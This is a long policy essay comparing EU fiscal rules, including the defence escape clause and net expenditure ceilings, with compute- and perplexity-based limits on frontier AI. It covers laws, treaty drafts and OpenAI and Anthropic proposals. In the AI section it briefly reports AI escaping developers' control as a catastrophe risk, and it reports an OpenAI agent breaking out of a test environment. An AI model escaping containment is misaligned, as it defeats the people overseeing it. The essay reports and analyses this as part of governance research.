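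BST Europe argued against using the clause at all, warning that this would probably amount to "an unplugging of the rules" and could provoke strong reactions in financial markets. It preferred to change the law to create a targeted, temporary exemption for defence. The narrow reading achieves much of what that exemption would, without a change in the law. It has also kept the rules in use. In November 2026 the Commission still found Croatia, Lithuania and Slovenia at risk of material non-compliance, although all three use the clause.

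### What counts as defence, and who checks?

The allowance covers all spending that statisticians classify as defence in the national accounts, including salaries, training, maintenance and equipment. A government does not have to show that it has bought anything new. The category is close to NATO's definition but leaves out retired soldiers' pensions and includes civil defence. Purchases financed by SAFE, an EU programme that lends governments money for defence, qualify automatically, even when they fall outside this category.

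National statistical offices compile the figures, and Eurostat checks them along with the rest of the deficit data. The Commission sets the exact allowance once recorded figures are available. For energy measures, it also has to assess what the government spent on each one, and Italy has promised updates every six months.

These checks can show whether spending counts as defence, but not whether a government would have spent the money without the clause. They are also slow. In October 2026, Heimberger found that official defence figures for 2025 were still unavailable in the required classification, so outsiders could not yet check the allowance for even the first year.

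Military equipment causes a further delay, because national accounts record it when it arrives rather than when the government orders or pays for it. In *The macroeconomic effects of defence spending*, a European Central Bank working paper, Checherita-Westphal and Særkjær (2026) estimated the gap between order and delivery from data on arms transfers. Their estimates range from zero years in Malta to four years in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden.

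The Commission therefore extended the exemption to equipment that arrives after 2028, if the government signed the contract by the end of that year. Without this extension, a country that ordered tanks in 2027 might lose its allowance just as the cost appeared in its accounts. But the Council's decisions set no final date for deliveries. With the four-year gap, a contract signed in late 2028 would lead to exempt spending in 2032. Governments also have a reason to sign as many contracts as they can before the deadline.

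### Why some indebted countries held back

The clause excuses overspending against the path but does not change the definition of the deficit or debt. Defence spending still counts towards the 3% limit, though the Commission can put off an excessive deficit procedure, as it did for Germany. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board recommends fiscal restraint for euro area* wrongly describes the spending as excluded from the deficit.

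Austria, for example, is already in a deficit procedure. According to Eunews (2026), the Council limited its net expenditure growth to 2.6% in 2025, 2.2% in both 2026 and 2027, and 2.0% in 2028, and wants its deficit below 3% of GDP by the end of 2028. Extra defence spending does not count as a failure to follow the path. But if Austria used its full allowance, its deficit in 2028 would be 1.2% of GDP higher, so it could comply every year and still miss the deadline. *Europas Aufrüstung bringt wenig Wachstum, aber hohe Kosten für die Staatshaushalte* (APA-OTS, 2026), a wiiw press release, lists a longer deficit procedure for Austria among the Parliament study's headline findings.

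Heimberger suggests that some governments with high debt avoided or limited their use of the clause because they expected extra borrowing to weaken their finances and require larger cuts later. When he wrote in October 2026, Italy had not yet activated the clause, and Portugal was making only limited use of it. Italy also had a more immediate reason, as its deficit was 3.1% of GDP in 2025, just above the limit, and Agence Europe noted that using the clause would complicate its exit from the excessive deficit procedure.

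Debt cannot fully explain which countries joined, because Belgium and Greece joined in the first round despite high debt. Italy, Portugal and Spain are also farther from Russia and had not increased defence spending much by 2024, so they may have had less to exempt. Still, the clause gives the most freedom to countries that can borrow cheaply and have deficits well below 3%. EU permission does not make lenders more willing to finance a highly indebted country's spending.

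### The bill after 2028

The exemption ends in 2028, apart from late deliveries, but most of the defence spending is meant to continue. The Commission expects governments to sustain it by gradually shifting money from other parts of their budgets. Heimberger and his co-authors conclude that the clause postpones the pressure to adjust, and that countries with high debts and deficits will have to adjust the most. These countries will need higher taxes, lower spending outside defence, or both. Heimberger considers social protection the most exposed item, because it makes up about 40% of government spending in the EU.

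A country that uses the full allowance ends 2028 with a deficit about 1.5% of GDP higher, before any effects on growth. Removing this over a four-year plan would take almost 0.4% of GDP a year, on top of any adjustment the country already has to make. Italy plans to use less of the allowance, 0.6% of GDP a year for defence and energy together, and some of the energy investment may end on its own. Even so, its government would bear the extra cost while it is still supposed to be adjusting until 2031.

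Faster growth will probably pay for only part of this. Heimberger argues that the gains in GDP are modest because much of the money goes on imports and personnel. Arms imports by European NATO members rose by 143% over 2021–2025, and the United States supplied 58% of them. The euro area's rescue fund, the ESM (2026), simulated a steady increase in defence spending over ten years. It found that about 25 cents of each euro comes back to the budget when governments spend the money on salaries, maintenance or imported equipment, and more than twice as much when they buy advanced equipment from European suppliers.

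Checherita-Westphal and Særkjær are somewhat more optimistic about growth. In data for up to 27 EU countries from 1999 to 2025, they found that an extra euro of defence spending raised GDP by about one euro at its peak, three to four years after governments ordered the equipment. The effect was much smaller in countries with high debt. They also found that each euro of investment led to about 30 cents of additional running costs, such as maintenance and staff, over five years. For equipment that arrives near the end of the exemption, most of these costs come after the exemption has ended.

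Gros and Hofer (2026), in *Readiness 2030 and the New Fiscal Framework*, make the case that the clause is affordable. Without it, they argue, governments would have had to make large cuts elsewhere to rearm quickly. They consider a country that raises its deficit gradually to 1.5% of GDP over four years and then gradually brings it back down. The extra deficits add about 6% of GDP to its debt:

0.375 + 0.75 + 1.125 + 1.5 + 1.125 + 0.75 + 0.375 = 6

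In Gros and Hofer's framework, the country then needs a primary balance only 0.12% of GDP higher than it otherwise would. By the debt equation, that is roughly the surplus that keeps extra debt of 6% of GDP stable when the interest rate is two points above growth. They calculate that the same debt would have required an adjustment of 0.30% of GDP under the old one-twentieth rule. They tested their method on Italy and found that it closely matched a full-scale model.

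The two studies mostly measure different costs. The 0.12% is the lasting cost of the extra debt after the government has brought its deficit back down. Heimberger is concerned with how the government brings it down, because that requires tax rises or spending cuts of up to 1.5% of GDP if defence spending stays high. Gros and Hofer accept that governments will eventually have to finance the spending in this way. Their result suggests that four years of extra borrowing need not make debt unsustainable, but only if the deficit then falls as their scenario assumes. If the deficit stays 1.5% of GDP higher, debt keeps rising by about that much every year.

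The Council could also extend the exemption by up to a year at a time. The law allows this only if the exceptional circumstances persist, and a continuing threat from Russia would meet that condition even if governments had made no progress in financing their defence budgets. Governments that have postponed the adjustment will have the strongest reasons to ask for more time.

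## Do governments control spending better than deficits?

The 2024 reform assumes that governments control spending better than deficits. Parliaments decide most spending before the year begins, but revenue, the other half of the deficit, depends on what people earn, buy and invest during the year. A deficit limit therefore makes a government responsible for the economy as well as for its budget. The government has to cut spending in a weak economy and can spend more in a strong one. A spending limit avoids this because it is not affected by revenue changes that the government did not decide on.

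Economists made this case years before the Commission adopted it. In *Reconciling risk sharing with market discipline*, Bénassy-Quéré, Brunnermeier and twelve other French and German economists (2018) wanted targets "under the direct control of the government". They proposed that spending should grow no faster than the economy's long-term income, and more slowly in countries that need to reduce their debt. Darvas, Martin and Ragot (2018) recommended almost the same rule in a paper for a French advisory council. VoxEU's *Revising the European fiscal framework, part 1* (2022) lists other similar proposals, including three from the European Fiscal Board between 2018 and 2020.

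### A recession under different rules

Suppose the invented country, with a GDP of €1,000 billion, plans to spend €500 billion and collect €480 billion. Its planned deficit is €20 billion, or 2% of GDP. A recession then leaves output 4% and revenue €20 billion below plan. If spending stays the same, the deficit doubles to €40 billion.

Under a 3% limit, measured for simplicity against planned GDP, the government has to reduce the deficit by €10 billion. Cutting spending by €10 billion is not enough, because cuts lower output and so revenue. Suppose each euro of cuts lowers output by 75 cents, as the Commission assumes, and each euro of lost output costs the budget 50 cents. A euro of cuts then reduces the deficit by only 62.5 cents:

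1 − (0.75 × 0.5) = 0.625

The government has to cut €16 billion, and output falls by another €12 billion.

A debt limit is even harsher. If the country had planned a debt of €600 billion, exactly 60% of GDP, the recession would raise the debt to €620 billion and lower GDP to €960 billion, bringing the ratio to 64.6%. To return to 60% within the year, the government would have to reduce its debt by €44 billion, and by more once the cuts reduced output.

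A structural balance rule requires no cuts if economists recognise the whole slump as temporary. If they mistake half of the lost output for lost capacity, the structural deficit appears to rise from 2% to 3%, and the government has to cut spending or raise taxes by a total of €10 billion. Under a spending ceiling, it can spend the planned €500 billion however economists judge the slump, and it borrows the missing €20 billion.

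The table adds a boom of the same size. The amounts leave out the effect of the government's response on output.

| Rule | Recession: revenue €20 billion lower | Boom: revenue €20 billion higher |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit limit of 3% | €10 billion to find | €30 billion of room |
| Debt limit of 60% | €44 billion to find | €44 billion of room |
| Structural deficit of 2%, correct estimate | No change | No change |
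| Structural deficit of 2%, half the change mistaken for capacity | €10 billion to find | €10 billion of room |
| Spending ceiling | No change | No change |

A ceiling can still be too tight in a severe crisis, when a government needs to spend more than it planned. Darvas, Martin and Ragot present simulations of French budgets from 1998 to 2017 under their rule. Spending would have grown more slowly in good years, and policy would have been less restrictive in 2011–2013. But the rule would have allowed less stimulus than France provided in 2009, so they wanted an escape clause. As Finland's case shows, a government can also keep to its ceiling and still face an excessive deficit procedure.

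### France's missing revenue

A government can also miss a deficit target without a recession. In autumn 2023, the French government expected deficits of 4.9% of GDP that year and 4.4% in 2024. France first reported 5.5% for 2023, and the 2024 deficit was 5.8%. Tax revenue in 2023 was about €21 billion (roughly 0.7% of GDP) below forecast, enough to explain that year's entire miss.

The economy had grown about as fast as the government expected, so correcting for the business cycle would have explained little of the shortfall. Most of it would have looked like a deterioration in the structural balance, although the government had not loosened its budget. In February 2024, the government lowered its growth forecast and cancelled €10 billion of planned spending by decree. It still missed the 2024 target by 1.4 points, partly because revenue started the year from a lower level.

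A net expenditure ceiling would not have required France to make cuts to offset the missing revenue, but France might still have exceeded it. In July 2023, the Council recommended that French net expenditure grow by no more than 2.3% in 2024, as a first step towards the new rules. In November, the Commission warned that the budget risked exceeding this limit, months before the size of the revenue shortfall became public. A spending rule could therefore have revealed a problem early, and one the government could act on.

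Under the ceiling, a government does not have to respond to a permanent loss of revenue until its next plan. A loss of 0.7% of GDP a year adds almost 3% of GDP to the debt over a four-year plan. France had no such delay because the Commission calculated its first path after the 2023 shortfall. The starting balance already included the larger deficit, which lowered the ceilings.

A spending rule also gives governments less reason to overestimate revenue. Darvas and his co-authors cite evidence that euro area governments tended to publish over-optimistic forecasts when they were most at risk of breaching the 3% deficit limit. Under a spending ceiling, an optimistic forecast of ordinary tax receipts does not let a government spend more.

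### What should a government answer for?

The controllability principle in accounting is a general version of the control argument. It holds that a company should judge managers only on what they control. A factory manager who decides how many people to employ but cannot influence the price of steel should answer for labour costs, not the steel price. Otherwise the manager's pay depends on luck, and working harder does not reduce that risk. The European Parliament and Council of the EU use similar reasoning when they exclude interest and cyclical unemployment benefits from net expenditure.

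In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström reached a different conclusion. He studied an owner who cannot see how hard a manager works and has to pay according to results. He proved that pay should also depend on any further signal that carries information about the manager's effort, even if luck affects it. Let *x* be the results the owner already uses, *y* the extra signal and *a* the manager's effort. The owner can ignore *y* only if the probability of observing both splits into two parts:

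f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

Effort appears only in the second part, which does not contain the extra signal *y*. So once the owner knows *x*, they learn nothing more about effort from *y*.

This informativeness principle can justify taking into account things a manager cannot influence. The steel price helps the owner tell whether low profits came from bad management or expensive steel. The state of the economy helps in the same way when judging a government. In the invented country's recession, an output loss of 4% is enough to explain the revenue loss of €20 billion, so that revenue loss cannot be used to judge the government's conduct. If revenue had fallen by €30 billion, the output loss would not explain the other €10 billion. That might be due to bad luck, but it might also be due to a poor forecast or lax tax collection.

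The argument that governments control spending better than deficits has a gap, because governments also control part of their revenue. Bénassy-Quéré and her co-authors warned that a government under a spending rule could "cheat" by collecting less tax instead of cutting tax rates. Unlike a rate cut, weak collection might not count against the spending ceiling. They wanted national fiscal councils to watch for this and lower the ceiling when it happened.

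So the informativeness principle favours counting revenue after correcting it for the economy. The structural balance was meant to do this, but estimates of it were inaccurate. In May 2017, the Commission estimated that Germany's structural balance would worsen by 0.25% of GDP that year. A year later, it estimated that the balance had improved by 0.35%. According to Darvas and colleagues, this revision of 0.6 percentage points was larger than the yearly improvement of 0.5% that the old rules normally required, even though the economy was stable and had no big shock. For the EU's older members outside the euro crisis countries, they found typical revisions of 0.5% to 1% of GDP.

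A spending ceiling depends on an estimate of potential growth, which economists typically revised by only 0.15 percentage points in the same countries. Governments spend about half of GDP, so an error of that size changes the budget balance by about 0.075% of GDP.

These figures give a rough idea of how much a noisy measure should count. If two measures of the same thing have independent, normally distributed errors, the best estimate weights each by one divided by the variance of its error. Taking 0.75% as a typical error for the structural balance, its errors are ten times as large as the ceiling's and their variance is 100 times as large:

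weight of the structural balance = 1 ÷ (1 + 100) ≈ 1%

Errors in the yields of tax measures would raise this to perhaps 2%. By this calculation, the EU lost little by dropping the structural balance from its yearly check of spending. But the calculation leaves out some of the structural balance's value, because it is the only one of the two indicators that includes tax collection.

Holmström's result therefore supports keeping some check on revenue alongside the spending ceiling. The 3% deficit limit is one, though it is crude because it does not separate luck from effort. But his model assumes that both sides agree in advance on what to measure. Governments dispute estimates and prefer the least demanding one, so an extra indicator can do harm even when it contains information. A limit on AI based on computing power would face the same trade-off if a risk estimate provided information about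 a developer's care that its computing use did not.

### Judgement instead of numbers

Blanchard, Leandro and Zettelmeyer (2020), in *Redesigning EU fiscal rules*, agree that governments have limited control over interest rates and growth, but they conclude that no numerical rule can work. Their argument starts from the largest primary surplus that a country can sustain politically and economically. When the interest rate is above growth, the highest debt it can carry is:

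highest debt = largest primary surplus × (1 + growth) ÷ (interest rate − growth)

If the largest surplus is 3% of GDP and the gap between interest and growth (divided by one plus growth) is also 3%, the limit is 100% of GDP. If the gap narrows to 1%, the limit rises to 300%. When growth exceeds the interest rate, as Blanchard and his co-authors expected in Germany and France for at least the next decade, the formula gives no limit.

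The largest possible surplus is just as hard to estimate. Italy's primary balance, adjusted for the business cycle, rose from a deficit of 2.7% of GDP in 1989 to a surplus of 8.8% in 1997, then fell back to zero by 2006. A government can evidently change its budget a great deal under pressure, but a single year's spending figure cannot show whether its successors will keep up the effort.

Blanchard and colleagues therefore propose standards instead of rules. Kluth, a newspaper columnist, compares a rule to a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and a standard to a ban on driving at "excessive speed". For public finances, the standard would be the Treaty's existing duty to avoid excessive deficits. The Commission would assess each country with a debt sustainability analysis that includes random shocks, and an independent institution, such as the European Court of Justice, would preferably settle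 disputes. Zettelmeyer, one of Blanchard's co-authors, had signed the proposal for a spending rule only two years earlier.

Standards use all relevant information, in line with Holmström's principle. But a finance minister preparing a budget would struggle to know in advance whether the budget complied, and judges would have to choose between debt projections. The 2024 reform adopted the debt analysis but used it to set a fixed number.

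### Do governments keep to spending rules more often?

If governments control spending better than deficits, they should break spending limits less often than deficit limits. International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff tested this by recording whether countries complied with each rule each year. *Expenditure Rules* (Debrun, 2014) reports that, from 1985 to 2012, countries were more likely to comply with expenditure rules than with budget balance rules. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours spending caps, quotes an IMF finding that countries met their expenditure rules more than two thirds of the time.

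*Expenditure Rules* (Cordes, Kinda and Muthoora, 2015), an IMF paper covering 33 such rules, comes closest to testing the control argument. The IMF paper found higher compliance where the government directly controlled the spending that the rule limited, according to *National Expenditure Rules in the EU* (Belu Manescu and Bova, 2020), a study by Commission economists.

Estimates of how often EU governments comply with national spending rules vary widely. A Commission study by Belu Manescu and Bova put compliance at about 78%, while *Numerical Expenditure Rules* (Reuter, 2015) found only 61% for eight rules between 2000 and 2014. Reuter included only rules written into law, whereas the Commission study also covers the multi-year ceilings of Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden. It found that governments kept to such ceilings more often than to limits on growth rates. Another study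 by Reuter, of 23 national fiscal rules of various kinds, found compliance of about 50%, so spending rules have an advantage, but not an overwhelming one.

Compliance also depends on how demanding a limit is. Debrun acknowledges that a high compliance rate may reflect a rule that never binds. *Fiscal Rules and the Compliance debate* (Nandelenga and Ellyne, 2020) covers 57 rules in 20 sub-Saharan African countries between 1997 and 2016. Average compliance was about 54%, and countries were more likely to meet debt rules than balanced-budget rules. Greater control is unlikely to explain this difference, because debt depends on interest, growth and decades of past budgets. A likely explanation is that many countries set their debt limits well above their existing debt.

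The averages also leave out rules after governments drop them. According to an IMF text quoted by the Cato Institute, countries had abandoned 10 of the 31 expenditure rules introduced since 1985. In six cases, the country had broken the rule in the year before abandoning it. Belgium, Canada and the United States dropped theirs because they had repaired their public finances in the 1990s.

A harder problem is that governments choose their own national rules, and those already determined to control spending may choose stricter ones. A new government elected to cut spending might also pass a spending rule in the same year, and the rule would then appear to have caused the cuts. Belu Manescu and Bova account for fixed differences between countries but acknowledge that this does not solve the problem. The EU sets paths for willing and unwilling governments alike, so these national records probably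 overstate how well its own ceilings will work. The mixed verdicts since 2025 are consistent with this.

Spending rules show less of an advantage in studies of budgets themselves. In Debrun's regressions, countries with an expenditure rule had primary balances about 0.8% of GDP higher, after allowing for past balances, debt and the business cycle. The figure for countries with balance or debt rules was almost the same. *The EU fiscal framework and national fiscal rules* (Lehtimäki and Kraemer, 2026) found that the Stability and Growth Pact had improved average budget balances, even though it focused mainly on deficits for most of its history.

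The case for spending rules looks stronger on pro-cyclical policy. Belu Manescu and Bova compared EU governments' planned budgets with the results for 1999–2016. When revenue was unexpectedly higher by 1% of GDP, governments without an expenditure rule spent about 0.6% of GDP more than planned, while those with a rule spent 0.25% more. The difference is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one this large up to a tenth of the time. The effect was close to zero under the best-designed rules with the widest coverage, but such rules applied in only a tenth of the cases.

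When Belu Manescu and Bova also accounted for balance rules, an expenditure rule alone made little difference. The two rules together cut the response from about 0.7% to 0.2% of GDP, though their separate effects were not statistically significant. This suggests that a spending limit works better alongside a balance limit than in place of one, which is another argument for the 3% limit.

### How much of its spending does a government control?

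Taken at face value, the same data show that governments predicted their revenue better than their own spending, which complicates the control argument. On average, spending was 0.7% of GDP higher than governments had planned a year earlier, while revenue was off by only about 0.2%. Spending surprises also varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.0% of GDP compared with 1.4% for revenue.

Part of the overshoot in the spending ratio comes from dividing by GDP. When the economy is smaller than forecast, revenue falls with it and its share of GDP barely changes, but unchanged spending becomes a larger share. Governments overestimated growth by 0.7 points on average. With spending at around half of GDP, that would raise the spending ratio by about 0.35 points, half of the average overshoot. Bank rescues after 2008 probably account for some of the largest surprises. The rest suggests governments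 often spent more than they had said they would, even though they could have refused. A rule can help governments restrain spending, but only spending they are able to refuse.

Pensions are the largest item of spending that governments may not control. Many countries link them by law to past inflation. Suppose the invented country spends €120 billion on pensions and inflation is 5% instead of 2%. The next year's pensions then cost an extra €3.6 billion, or 0.36% of GDP, which is enough to exceed the EU's yearly threshold of 0.3%. France raised basic pensions by 5.3% in January 2024 because of such a link, during its revenue shortfall. Parliament could have suspended the increase, but that would have broken a promise to millions of pensioners.

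Similarly, a government sets doctors' fees, hospital budgets and drug prices, but patients and doctors decide how much treatment takes place. If the invented country's health spending of €80 billion grows by 5% instead of 3%, the extra cost is €1.6 billion, about half the yearly threshold.

Some national rules avoid the difficulty by leaving these costs out. Belu Manescu and Bova report that Austria and Spain excluded social security from their rules, which removed about 38% and 40% of total spending respectively. Finland instead set its ceilings only for central government and adjusted them for prices. The EU's net expenditure includes pensions and health care at every level of government. That makes the ceiling harder to keep to in any one year, but a rule meant to control debt can hardly ignore costs that grow as the population ages. Over the four or five years of a plan, a government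 can change how it indexes pensions, raise the retirement age or renegotiate drug prices. The argument that governments control spending better than deficits is therefore stronger for the cumulative limit than for the yearly one.

More time helps less with regional and local spending. A national government agrees the path with the EU, but the path also covers spending by regions and towns that have their own elected leaders and often their own taxes. In Reuter's data, countries complied with rules for central government in 67% of years and with rules for the whole public sector in 58%. This gap fits the control argument, although eight rules are a small sample.

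In September 2024, French ministers warned that fast-growing local spending could by itself worsen that year's public accounts by €16 billion, more than the €10 billion in spending they had cancelled in February. French mayors do not answer to the Council for the national expenditure path. Until a country divides its spending ceiling among levels of government, its finance minister has to answer for budgets that other levels set. Gordo lists coordination between these levels among the problems that the 2024 reform left open.

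## What do existing and proposed AI limits bind?

Some AI researchers want a ceiling on the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developers' control. Because no instrument measures that risk, laws and proposals mostly rely on something easier to count, such as the computing power used to train a model.

### From chips to probabilities

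The table starts with the quantity that developers control most and ends with the one they control least.

| Quantity | Who measures it | When the figure is available |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and spending | Developers, chipmakers and cloud companies, from their sales and rental records | Before training |
| Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model | The developer | Roughly before training, more exactly afterwards |
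| Compute used in operation | Whoever runs the model | While the model is running |
| Tested capabilities | The developer, outside testers and government institutes | Once there is a model to test |
| Estimated probability of catastrophe | Nobody measures it, but experts estimate it | At any time, without confirmation |

A developer decides how many chips to buy or rent, but the same chips can train a new model, answer users' questions or forecast the weather. A limit on chips therefore restricts a company's options without showing how it uses the chips. Chips are the only item in the table that a government already restricts directly. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

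Training compute is more specific. A developer can estimate it in advance from its plans:

training compute = chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × seconds

Suppose a lab has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. If it runs them at 40% of that speed for 90 days, it performs about 6 × 10^25 operations. The lab can stop at any point, much as a finance minister can refuse to approve more spending.

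The developer has less control over the compute used to run a model, which depends on how many people use it and for what. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with enough chips can run it. This compute has also become more important. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most AI laws assume that capabilities come from training ever larger models, while companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model does more computation before it answers.

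Capabilities resemble budget deficits, since they depend partly on decisions and partly on surprises. A developer chooses the data and methods but must test the model to learn what it can do, and a better tester may find abilities that an earlier one missed. Several AI companies have nevertheless adopted safety policies with capability thresholds, which require safeguards or a halt when a model passes a certain test. Risk thresholds, which limit estimated harm, are even harder to apply because experts disagree widely about the estimates.

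### The thresholds in law

The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable.

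California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release such a model. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

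New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure of 10^26 and takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor and legislators later agreed to remove that ban, leaving duties to publish and report.

All three laws therefore contain compute thresholds that trigger duties but forbid nothing by themselves. A company that meets the duties may train a model with 10^28 FLOP or more. The EU's budget rules use debt of 60% of GDP in a similar way. A country above that level receives a reference trajectory and closer supervision but can keep borrowing.

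Some of the most capable models may not reach the American thresholds. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, these include models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. If McCandlish's figures include all the compute that California counts, those models fall outside its definition of a frontier model, though the EU's lower threshold may still apply to them.

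### Proposals for real ceilings

A compute cap is a level that developers may not exceed. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, proposed two in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would limit training a model to 10^27 FLOP and running it to 10^20 operations a second, which is about the speed of 100,000 H100 chips at full capacity. The second cap covers compute that the three laws leave out, since their thresholds count only the compute used to make a model.

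The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), published a stricter draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and allow training between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring. It would separately cap further training of existing models at 10^23. Owners would also have to place any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. Running at 40% of full speed, the largest cluster allowed outside such a facility would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

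The last column below shows how long the invented lab's 20,000 chips would take to reach each level.

| Training compute | Where the figure appears | Effect above it | Time for the invented lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty | Ban | 1.4 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Extra duties | 2 weeks |
| 10^26 FLOP | California and New York | Extra duties | 5 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre's essay | Ban | 4 years |

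The two proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand. Aguirre's would not have stopped any of the Claude models that McCandlish described, whereas MIRI's is below the compute that leading developers were already using by 2023. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed cap allows more effective compute (compute adjusted for these improvements) over time. For this reason, MIRI's draft would restrict research into more efficient algorithms, but such research is much harder to monitor than a data centre.

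The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. To set such limits, the government would need a measure of capability that developers accept, and in late 2026 two of the largest AI companies disagreed publicly about which measure to use.

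### Perplexity

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) noted that this left open how to measure the pace. On 22 November, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested an answer in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), proposing that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

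Developers build a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. During reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code, and the training process strengthens whatever earns a high score. Perplexity measures the result of the first stage only. Testers take text that the model has not seen, record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms over all *N* tokens:

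log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

This average is also called the pretraining loss, and lower is better. If a model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, its loss would be (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04. A perfect predictor would score zero, but some of what people write is unpredictable, so nobody knows how close to zero a model can get.

OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed set of its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that its models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 47% over this range. That looks like a small gain for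 such a large change in ability, and a limit based on loss would have to distinguish values only a few hundredths apart.

The pace has also changed. In an analysis of the scores for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects the next group of new capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old pace but less than five months at the new one. However, Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is partly an artefact,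 and that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. They would also agree on ways to test models and check one another's safety claims, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

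A perplexity limit would catch efficiency gains that a compute cap misses. If a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, its loss, and therefore its perplexity, can fall while its training compute stays the same. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz preferred perplexity to compute for this reason, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. However, developers would have somewhat less control over perplexity than over compute. They plan their training compute in advance, but they can only forecast the loss and then measure it during training. They can still stop before crossing a perplexity limit, which they cannot do with a limit on an ability they discover only after training.

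### The proposal of 30 November

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would be "evolving", so they could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

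Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and tied the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. They argued that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules. OpenAI had suspended work on its strongest models in September after one of its AI agents broke out of a test environment, and they said this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

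*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the essay, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on a first proposal, especially one that came with years of confidential data. But the EU's experience suggests that the missing parts matter at least as much as the indicator. The EU publishes ceilings, the Commission checks compliance and EU law allows fines, yet governments still exceed their paths.

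### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

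He argues first that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses against scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives these figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
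| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. According to Epoch AI, which created the original index, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 22 points represent roughly a year and a half of progress. An agreement not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan's view is that a low loss indicates a minimum level of capability but no maximum.

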